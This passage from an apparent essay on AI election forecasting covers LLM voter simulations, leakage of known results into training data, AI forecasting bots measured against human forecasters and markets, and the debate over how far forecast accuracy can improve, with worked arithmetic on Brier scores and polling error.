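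The pooled data could have helped modellers decide whether to treat Kamala Harris as an incumbent in 2024. Northeastern University reported that incumbents were more likely to win, but that their advantage did not carry over to another candidate from the same party. This would have been a reason to give Joe Biden a bonus but not Harris. However, Silver thought the incumbent's advantage had largely disappeared in the United States, so modellers would still have had to decide how typical the country is.

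Other countries also provide examples of events that are rare in US elections. In a post applying their data to Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, the researchers pointed out that forecasting models generally ignore the possibility that a leader will try to undermine the result.

The electoral college causes a separate problem. The United States was the only country in the study that doesn't choose its leader by popular vote, so the researchers modelled its vote shares. In 2016 they gave Hillary Clinton an 84% chance of victory, according to *Study suggests polling is still best predictor of election outcomes* (2017). She won the popular vote by about 2 points but lost the presidency. The forecast's Brier score is 0.026 when scored on the popular vote and 0.706 when scored on the presidency.

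Modellers can also pool presidential elections with races for Congress and governor, but these differ from presidential races too. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that the error shared by all polls of a race was nearly twice as large in Senate races as in presidential ones. A model that assumed the same error for both would overstate the uncertainty in presidential races or understate it in Senate races.

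### Predicting each voter from personal data

In 2025, on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Silver whether a technology company could forecast elections best by feeding everyone's Facebook posts into a sufficiently complicated model. Silver doubted it, even though he thought he could predict a person's vote with about 90% accuracy from a name and a zip code. The name suggests sex, race and age, and the zip code suggests social and economic position. Silver gave no source for the 90%, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

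He argued that elections are decided by one or two percentage points, so a method can be right about most individuals and still wrong about the result. Suppose 1,000 people vote, 510 for candidate A and 490 for candidate B. Two methods could each predict 900 of the votes correctly and still pick different winners.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| A's voters wrongly assigned to B | 50 | 60 |
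| B's voters wrongly assigned to A | 50 | 40 |
| Predicted votes for A | 510 | 490 |
| Predicted votes for B | 490 | 510 |
| Predicted result | A wins by 2 points | B wins by 2 points |

The second method picks the wrong winner because slightly more of its mistakes favour B. The error on the margin is twice the difference between the rates of the two kinds of mistake, or 2 × (6% − 4%) = 4 points. A more accurate method that predicted 95% of votes correctly would also be wrong by 4 points if its 50 mistakes split 35 to 15.

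A larger electorate reduces only the random part of the error. If a method made 100,000 random mistakes about a million voters, they would nearly cancel out, leaving a typical error of 0.06 percentage points in the margin. If 60% of those mistakes favoured one candidate, the error would be about 4 points, and a larger electorate would not reduce it.

Names and zip codes also change very little between elections. Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 points in 2020 and Trump won it by 1.5 in 2024, a swing of 6 points in an electorate made up mostly of the same people. To detect a swing like that, a model needs other information, such as polls or people's recent posts.

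Silver's other objection was that AI models built on personal data lack the track record of polls. Forecasters can compare polls with election results as far back as 1936, so they know how wrong polls tend to be at a given time before an election. A company could check its AI model's predictions against the results in thousands of voting precincts, but if it had underestimated the same kind of voter everywhere, it would mostly be seeing the same mistake repeated.

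Sathiaraj, Cassidy and Rohli (2017), in *Improving Predictive Accuracy in Elections*, tried a version of this approach. They gave each voter a score based on registration records, polls and data on political donors, then used the scores to estimate the vote under different assumptions about turnout. In tests on US Senate elections and elections for governor of Louisiana, the predictions they made several days before the vote were accurate to within 1%.

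Few polls are that accurate, but the tests covered only a few elections and the method used polls as an input. The forecast also depends heavily on the assumed turnout. Suppose each candidate has 500,000 supporters. If 62% of one candidate's supporters vote and 60% of the other's do, the first wins by 310,000 to 300,000, or 1.6 points. A forecaster who prepares several turnout scenarios has to choose one before the election, because afterwards it is easy to find one that fits the result.

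### Simulating voters with language models

Language models have read a great deal about how different kinds of people think and vote, and some researchers use them in place of survey respondents. The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect profiles of people, giving characteristics such as age, race, education and income, from a census or a survey.
2. Put each profile into a prompt, often with information about the candidates, and ask the model how that person would vote.
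3. Weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the state's voters.
4. Add up the weighted votes.

Weighting corrects for too many graduates among the profiles, but not for a model's errors about how a group votes. Suppose voters without a degree make up 60% of a state and the model overstates their support for Democrats by 5 points. Even if the model is right about everyone else, its forecast will overstate the Democrats' vote share by 3 points and their margin by 6.

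A model can also get the total wrong by treating people as more predictable than they are. For example, if 60% of voters are in a group that votes 60% Democratic, and the other 40% are in a group that votes 45% Democratic, the Democrats' true share is 54%. If the model always gives the more likely answer for each person, everyone in the first group votes Democratic and nobody in the second group does, so the simulated share is 60%.

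Raising a language model's temperature setting makes its answers more varied. *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of the 2024 US election, used a temperature of 0.7 for its main result to get more diverse and realistic voters. Most of its other experiments used zero, which gives the least varied answers. Another solution is soft voting, which adds up the model's probabilities for each party instead of counting one vote per simulated voter.

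The profiles themselves can be unrepresentative. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) describes a test on people from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The researchers started with 5,521 people and kept the 2,882 with no missing values for any of 11 items, including the race of the person's spouse. If unmarried people had a missing value for that item, the researchers dropped them all, and the remaining sample would probably lean Republican because married Americans do.

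### How the simulations did

*ElectionSim* (2024) made its forecast before the 2024 election. It took its population from the 2020 ANES and 2022 census data because newer figures were not yet available. In the simulation, Harris won 8 of 15 battleground states, and the researchers concluded that she had "a certain advantage". Trump won the election. Picking the wrong winner in such a close race doesn't prove that the method is bad, but it gives no reason to prefer the simulation to polls.

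*FlockVote* came closer, although it appeared a year after the election. It simulated 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states, mainly with an April 2024 version of Qwen, a Chinese model chosen to limit American political bias. Trump won six of the seven states in the simulation and all seven in the election. A forecast that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right only about North Carolina.

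But six out of seven is less impressive than it sounds, because a simulation that favours one candidate will usually do so in every state. Suppose a simulation has no information about the race and its errors in any two states have a correlation of 0.5. It would still give Trump at least six of the seven states a quarter of the time, compared with 6% if the errors were independent.

The states were also too close for 1,000 simulated voters to separate the candidates reliably. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin between the candidates has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and Trump won Wisconsin by less than a point and Michigan and Pennsylvania by less than two. Researchers can cheaply simulate more voters, but this won't correct any bias the model has towards one candidate.

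*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated election results moved further from the real ones as a language model invented more details about each voter. One test used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, both to write the voter profiles and to cast the votes. The results probably got worse because the invented details reflected the model's assumptions about people rather than the actual electorate.

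Better prompts have been more useful. *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning* (2024) and the related *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) compared three ways of prompting a model. The best gave the model information about the particular election and had it reason in several steps before choosing a vote. In one example from 2020, only this method predicted Ohio's result accurately.

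### Did the model already know the result?

The Ohio example has a weakness, because the model's training data probably included the state's result. *A Large-Scale Simulation* warns that a model can appear to simulate the voters of 2020 when it is really recalling the result. The paper therefore repeats its tests on the 2024 election, using models whose training data it describes as older than 2024. One of these, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024, after the election, so its training data could include the result if that description is wrong.

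Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcome and found a 52% gap in Brier scores.

In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's models the profiles of people from a survey panel and compared the simulated vote with the result of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. GPT-4o's average error was similar to that of late estimates from three Czech polling agencies. This is accurate for an election with many parties, but GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, two years after the vote, so it may have included the outcome.

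The researchers also had the models estimate the election result directly and measured the error of those estimates. If a model's direct estimate is as accurate as its simulation of thousands of voters, the simulation has added nothing. They also compared the simulations with the votes that panel members had reported. This is useful because even a perfect simulation of the panel would repeat any error caused by an unrepresentative panel.

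Even when a model's knowledge of the result has been removed, the researchers still know it. They may try several prompts and, without meaning to cheat, settle on one that gives the right answer. Recording a model's answers during the campaign prevents this. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) questioned models throughout the 2024 campaign on subjects including each candidate's share of the vote and how each state would vote.

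*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) suggests that language models might be most useful where polls are sparse or expensive. This is a sensible aim because the models are cheap to run, but these are also the places where forecasters have the least evidence to check whether a simulation is right.

### Letting a general AI forecaster read the evidence

The best reply to Silver's argument about sparse data is that an AI system can learn to forecast elections from more than past election results. Its language model's training data includes text about past campaigns, polling errors and the methods of other forecasters. Its developers can improve its calibration on thousands of questions about other subjects. When someone asks about a Senate race, its scaffold can find the latest polls, market prices and statistical forecasts.

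People rely on the same kind of general knowledge. Neither Silver nor any superforecaster has lived through enough presidential elections to learn to forecast them from those elections alone. The shortage of elections therefore hinders people as well as AI, so AI doesn't have to overcome it to match them.

The plain bots that Metaculus runs rely on a summary of the news, but commercial systems do more research. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten described a trial of FutureSearch's forecaster on a question about the common cold. The system used three subagents, cited 212 sources and produced a probability in five minutes for $8. At that price, it could forecast 35 Senate races every day from August to the election for about $27,000.

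Frequent updates would be useful, since *The New York Times* found that both polls and statistical forecasts were out of date near election day in 2026. An AI system can read a new poll within minutes, but it can't make up for a lack of new polls.

General forecasting advice may also suit elections badly. For example, Metaculus's prompt includes a reminder to lean towards the status quo, which in the 2026 Senate elections was a Republican majority, and Democrats won. A good model might account for an election being a scheduled opportunity for change, but whether to follow the reminder is a judgement call much like the ones Silver described.

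An informal trial two weeks before the midterms shows how much these systems depend on other people's data. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

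The trial is weak evidence about accuracy because Wheeler asked for a winner rather than a probability. A chatbot would have changed its answer if its estimate fell from 52% to 48%, but not if it fell from 95% to 55%. But Wheeler identified a real problem when he called the unanimous first round "one opinion in ten costumes". The chatbots agreed because they drew on much the same sources, so their agreement added little evidence beyond the sources themselves.

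An AI system can make the same mistake with the sources themselves. Suppose a statistical model, a prediction market and a political analyst each give a candidate a 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1. If they had independent evidence and the odds had been even before any of it, the combined odds would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a 96% chance. If all three had mainly read the same polls, the right answer would be close to 75%. A good forecaster has to work out how much the sources' evidence overlaps, and can't do that from the market price.

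Silver also depends on other people's polls, so that dependence alone doesn't make AI worse than him. It matters more whether the AI system adds anything to the polls, models and markets it uses. Most systems added nothing on ForecastBench's market questions, which cover many subjects.

### How well have bots forecast elections?

Bots already forecast elections in live tournaments. The Metaculus Cup has included a question on who would win Nepal's elections, and Preseen's bot read official Ethiopian results for another Cup question. "Elections" was also one of 17 categories in the spring 2026 bot tournament. But Metaculus's analysis of that tournament gives no separate score for elections, so the near-tie between the best bots and the professionals doesn't show how well either group forecast elections.

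A separate score for elections would probably have been too uncertain to help. If the 99 questions that both sides answered were spread evenly over the 17 categories, only about six concerned elections. Judging by how much scores varied across all the questions, the margin of error on six would be about 19 points. That is almost as large as the professionals' biggest lead in any season, which was 20 points in spring 2025.

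Even much larger samples can be inconclusive. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test of AIA Forecaster on 64 market questions in August 2025. The system had a Brier score of 0.100, but its developers said that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

### AI forecasts of the 2026 midterms

The midterms were a good opportunity to compare AI systems with markets and statistical models on the same questions, but nobody appears to have published a scored comparison by early December. The final probabilities that Morris listed came from statistical models and prediction markets, and Good Judgment's comparison covered only its superforecasters and Polymarket. Mantic, Cassi and FutureSearch have no public scores for these elections either.

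Preseen forecast at least one relevant question, whether Abdul El-Sayed would win the Senate race in Michigan. De Neufville linked to the forecast in August, but his post didn't give the probability. The Democrat won. The day before the election, the superforecasters had given the Democrat an 84% chance and Polymarket had given 75%. Anyone who wanted to score Preseen's August forecast would need to compare it with prices from August, when people knew less.

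The nearest thing to a forecast by bots came from the Metaculus community. At some point before the vote, Metaculus' *2026 US Midterm Elections* gave Democrats a 95.8% chance of winning the House and a 72.1% chance of winning the Senate. The Senate forecast has a Brier score of 0.078, slightly worse than Polymarket's, whose final price was 76%. The dashboard is undated, so the community may have had less information than the market did on election day. It also doesn't show bots' forecasts separately from people's.

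The community's forecasts show that testing an AI system on both chambers would reveal little more about its skill than testing it on one, because forecasters expected the chambers to move together. They put the chance of Republicans winning the House while Democrats won the Senate at 0.1%. If the two results were independent, that chance would be about 3% (4.2% × 72.1%).

Individual races would make a better test, but at the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, 35 Senate races count as only about 4.5 independent tests. Scoring the forecasts daily would also show which system reacted sooner to news.

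Researchers may be able to make such a comparison without running a new tournament. ForecastBench takes questions from Polymarket and Metaculus and publishes the AI systems' forecasts, so its files probably include forecasts on the midterms. They would also show the market price each system saw, so researchers could check whether the systems had improved on that price, which Wheeler's trial could not show.

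## Is there a limit to accuracy that neither people nor AI can pass?

The best AI systems forecast nearly as well as the best people, but they may not surpass them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think few tasks are like chess, where human limitations let computers far outperform people. They argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, and that people are already close to the limit that chance sets.

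According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor's earlier doctoral research was about how poorly AI predicts social outcomes, and he and Narayanan found serious flaws in studies that used AI to predict civil wars.

Narayanan and Kapoor would be right whether AI matched people in 2026, as Cowen thought possible, or in 2040, as Silver expected, provided it then went no further. A near-tie like the one in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament is consistent with their view. Hardly anyone disputes that some error is unavoidable, so the disagreement is about how close people already are to the limit.

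### The part of the score that nobody can improve

Suppose an event has a probability *p* of happening, given all the available information, and a forecaster gives it a probability *f*. If the event happens, the Brier score is (1 − *f*)², and if it doesn't, the score is *f*². The expected score is therefore:

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The last term is the penalty for giving a probability other than *p*, and a good enough forecaster can reduce it to zero. The term *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't contain *f*, so no forecaster can change it. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

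| Forecast for an event with a 70% chance | Unavoidable part | Avoidable part | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The limit applies to the expected score, so a lucky forecaster can still beat it. For example, someone who said 100% would score zero if the event happened. Chance can also push a score above its expected value, especially when there are few events, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out. Over 100 independent questions like the one in the table, a perfect forecaster would usually score between 0.17 and 0.25.

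Human scores show roughly how large the unavoidable part of a forecasting score could be, but not how small. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters scored 0.08, so the unavoidable part on those questions was probably no more than about 0.08. If it was 0.07, AI could have improved on their score only slightly, but if it was 0.02, AI could have improved on it a lot. Good calibration doesn't show that forecasts are as accurate as possible either. If 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance do happen, they may all have had a 70% chance, or half may have had a 90% chance and half a 50% chance. In the second case, a better-informed forecaster could have told the two halves apart.

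This is why *p* depends on what counts as available information. Suppose the public polls give a candidate a 70% chance of winning, and someone discovers which way the polls are wrong. If the discovery is equally likely to raise the chance to 90% or lower it to 50%, the unavoidable part of the score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. With complete foreknowledge, every probability would be 0 or 100% and the limit would be zero.

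Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between uncertainty that more research could remove and uncertainty that comes from how events will unfold. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade mostly reflects the second kind of uncertainty, which more observations are unlikely to remove.

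*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues that the difference is only one of degree. It notes that a quarter of Metaculus forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, while another quarter put it at 40% or more. These forecasts can't all be close to *p*, because either 16% or 40% must be at least 12 points away from it, which adds at least 0.014 to that forecast's expected score. The forecasters' median could still be close to the limit.

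The same distinction matters for AI. Nobody has time to read all the public information. A bot that reads official documents in a foreign language may get closer to *p* than a person who can't read them. But if a president hasn't yet decided whether to go to war, no document contains the decision.

### What sport and films suggest

Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how close people are to the limit. Daniel Reeves, who also expects AI to end up at most slightly ahead of people, bases his case on a study he co-wrote, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel et al., 2010). It compared betting markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of American football and baseball games and about 100 films.

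One football model used only home advantage and each team's record over its last 16 games. It took the average home team's 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' records. If the home team had won 75% of its games and the visitors 50%, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance. The table shows the typical error in predicting the final margin and the Brier scores for predicting the winner.

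| Method | Typical error on the margin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 points | 0.24 |
| Home advantage and recent records | 13.7 points | 0.22 |
| Betting markets | 13.3 points | 0.21 |

The markets had only 3% less error than the model with recent records. For films, a market predicted opening-weekend revenue with 6% less error than a model based on the number of screens and web searches. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information soon stops helping much, and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

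But the study doesn't show where the limit is. A market and a simple model can have similar errors because little else is knowable, or because both lack the same useful information. The researchers tried to improve on the football market with a simple adjustment for which teams were playing, but the error stayed at 13.3 points. Other changes might still reduce it.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026), Reeves extends this lesson to most things people want to predict, which he thinks are about as hard to forecast as next month's weather. But he limits this claim to the next couple of years and says "all bets are off" for a true superintelligence.

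### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answers Reeves in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He argues that 3% looks small only because most of the error in football forecasts can't be removed. Adding the teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and switching to the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much.

He also thinks that sport is a poor guide to geopolitics because leagues try to keep results uncertain. Salary caps and draft systems even out the teams, and few people would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. Nobody designs world events to be uncertain. The best team in a league might have a 90% chance of beating the worst, but a forecaster can be at least 99% sure that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

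Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the football test on games between winning and losing teams, which made up 37% of the sample, and the markets' lead over the model that used recent records was still small. Alexander isn't convinced, because the scores on geopolitical questions look so different. The markets' Brier score in sport was 0.04 better than the score for answering 50% every time, while the professionals' score on Metaculus was 0.13 better.

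That comparison shows that Metaculus questions are more predictable than football games, but it doesn't show that anyone can beat the professionals. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% can expect to score 0.01, which is 0.24 better than answering 50%, and no forecaster can expect a better score. A set with many such questions will produce a large gap between forecasters' scores and the score for always answering 50%, even if nobody has any room to improve.

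Alexander then estimates how good AI might get by assuming that it will surpass people by as much as some earlier advance surpassed what came before. He uses a Metaculus skill scale and puts the best AI system at about 30, the professionals at 35 and a perfect score at 100. He bases one estimate on Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a very strong record, and another on the lead that computers now have over the best chess players.

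The table also shows what these scores would mean for events that a prediction market puts at 50% and that then happen. The last column gives the AI system's Brier score if it is well calibrated, compared with the market's 0.25.

| Size of AI's lead over people | Highest AI skill score | AI's average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
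| Like Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Like computers' lead in chess | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

The increase from 50% to 54% is more useful than it sounds, because 54% is an average over forecasts that point both ways. Suppose an AI system could divide the market's 50% questions into two equal groups, one with a 64% chance and the other with a 36% chance. Among the events that happened, 64% would come from the first group, so the system's average forecast for them would be 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. Many people who make decisions based on market prices would find it useful to know which group a question belongs to.

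Alexander says his estimates are rough. He gives Samotsvety a score of 50 based on the team's own account of its record, but a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. With 40, the highest AI score would fall from 65 to 45 in the second row and by at least 30 points in the third. The method also assumes that AI will improve substantially on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Alexander's conclusion that the odds are about 70 to 30 in favour of AI going far beyond the best people is therefore mostly a judgement.

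AI Futures Project gives a more general reason to expect some improvement. Professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020. Anyone who assumed that the best performance at the time was the limit would have been wrong each time. The group accepts that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields. Past improvements also can't show how much room is left.

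### How far ahead can anyone see?

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look, partly because the best achievable score gets worse. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters did much better in a question's last week than in its first. In the earlier election example, a two-point lead gave a candidate about a 75% chance of winning on the eve of the vote and 66% a hundred days before. Even a forecaster who gave the right probability both times could expect to score 0.19 on the eve and 0.22 at the earlier date.

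However, some long-range error is avoidable. Erikson and Wlezien, whose research Goel and colleagues cite, pointed out that a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken and so overstates the leader's chances, especially far from an election. After Erikson and Wlezien corrected for this, their poll-based forecasts beat a well-known election market.

Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that AI can't overcome the limits on very long-range forecasting, and cites the meteorologist who described the butterfly effect. In a chaotic system, small errors grow rapidly. Suppose an error doubles every two days and makes a forecast useless after 12 days. Halving the initial error would add two useful days, and reducing it to a thousandth would add about 20 more than the original 12. Nobody has shown that politics behaves like this, and some political features, such as election dates, are predictable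 years ahead.

There is little evidence about how well either people or AI forecast over long periods. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warned that the best forecasters were an imperfect fit for long-term questions. ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, but nobody can score the ten-year forecasts made in 2024 until 2034. A tie between AI and people on questions that resolve within months is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could do better over a decade.

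### Do more information and more forecasters still help?

If a forecast is at the limit, neither public information nor another person's opinion can improve it. Researchers can therefore test whether a forecast is at the limit by trying to improve it.

Prediction markets may not be at the limit, since combining AIA Forecaster's predictions with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. ForecastBench's superforecasters also scored better than the market price, but once Dominus allowed for the 527 forecasters tested, their lead was too small to rule out luck. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is weak evidence because people with losing systems have less reason to talk about them, and Alexander attributes some of these profits to speed and diligence.

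It is harder to tell whether the best human teams have room to improve, but they may on at least one subject, AI progress. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. One such miss could be bad luck, but forecasters could correct for a consistent error in one direction. However, some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a pattern.

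Combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters know different things, which is the idea behind *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. Alone, each can expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Averaging their forecasts gives 0.19, and a forecaster who had both clues and used them properly would score 0.18. If both had the same clue, combining their forecasts would gain nothing.

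Adding more of the same can even make forecasts less accurate, as Wilson found with the team that included every bot. AI is more likely to pass people by finding information they miss or drawing better conclusions from it.

### What would settle the argument?

In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI. Beating superforecasters or a respected forecasting platform on a representative set of questions would count.

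The main tests don't show that this happened. Metaculus's professionals were still slightly ahead in the summer, and Dominus found that no AI system on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price. The best bot outscored most of the professionals (six of ten), but luck probably helped it. The professionals could also use AI tools, which made them harder to beat than the people Ren and Khoja had in mind. Even a clear win over individuals would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who were mainly thinking of teams with simple tools.

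Their prediction would look right if AI scores levelled off near those of the best human teams while AI models kept improving at other tasks. A plateau in forecasting would be weak evidence of a limit if the models had stopped improving in general. Alexander would look right if AI clearly beat a human team on the same live questions in several seasons.

The reason for the lead would also matter. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If AI led only because it was better calibrated, people could catch up by using a formula to adjust their probabilities. A lead in resolution, the ability to tell which events will happen, would be much stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

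A small lead would take a long time to confirm. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, the professionals' forecasts are always ten percentage points too high or too low, and an AI system always forecasts 70%. The AI system would lead by only 2 to 3 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head score. Judging by how much scores varied in spring 2026, Metaculus would need about 400 questions that both sides forecast, or four seasons' worth, to have a good chance of detecting that lead.

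In July 2026 Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI keeps gaining 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's skill scale, the best systems will be about 17 points ahead of the professionals by July 2028, and the result will be obvious. If they level off just above the professionals, both sides may be able to claim they were right, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a lead would be meaningful.
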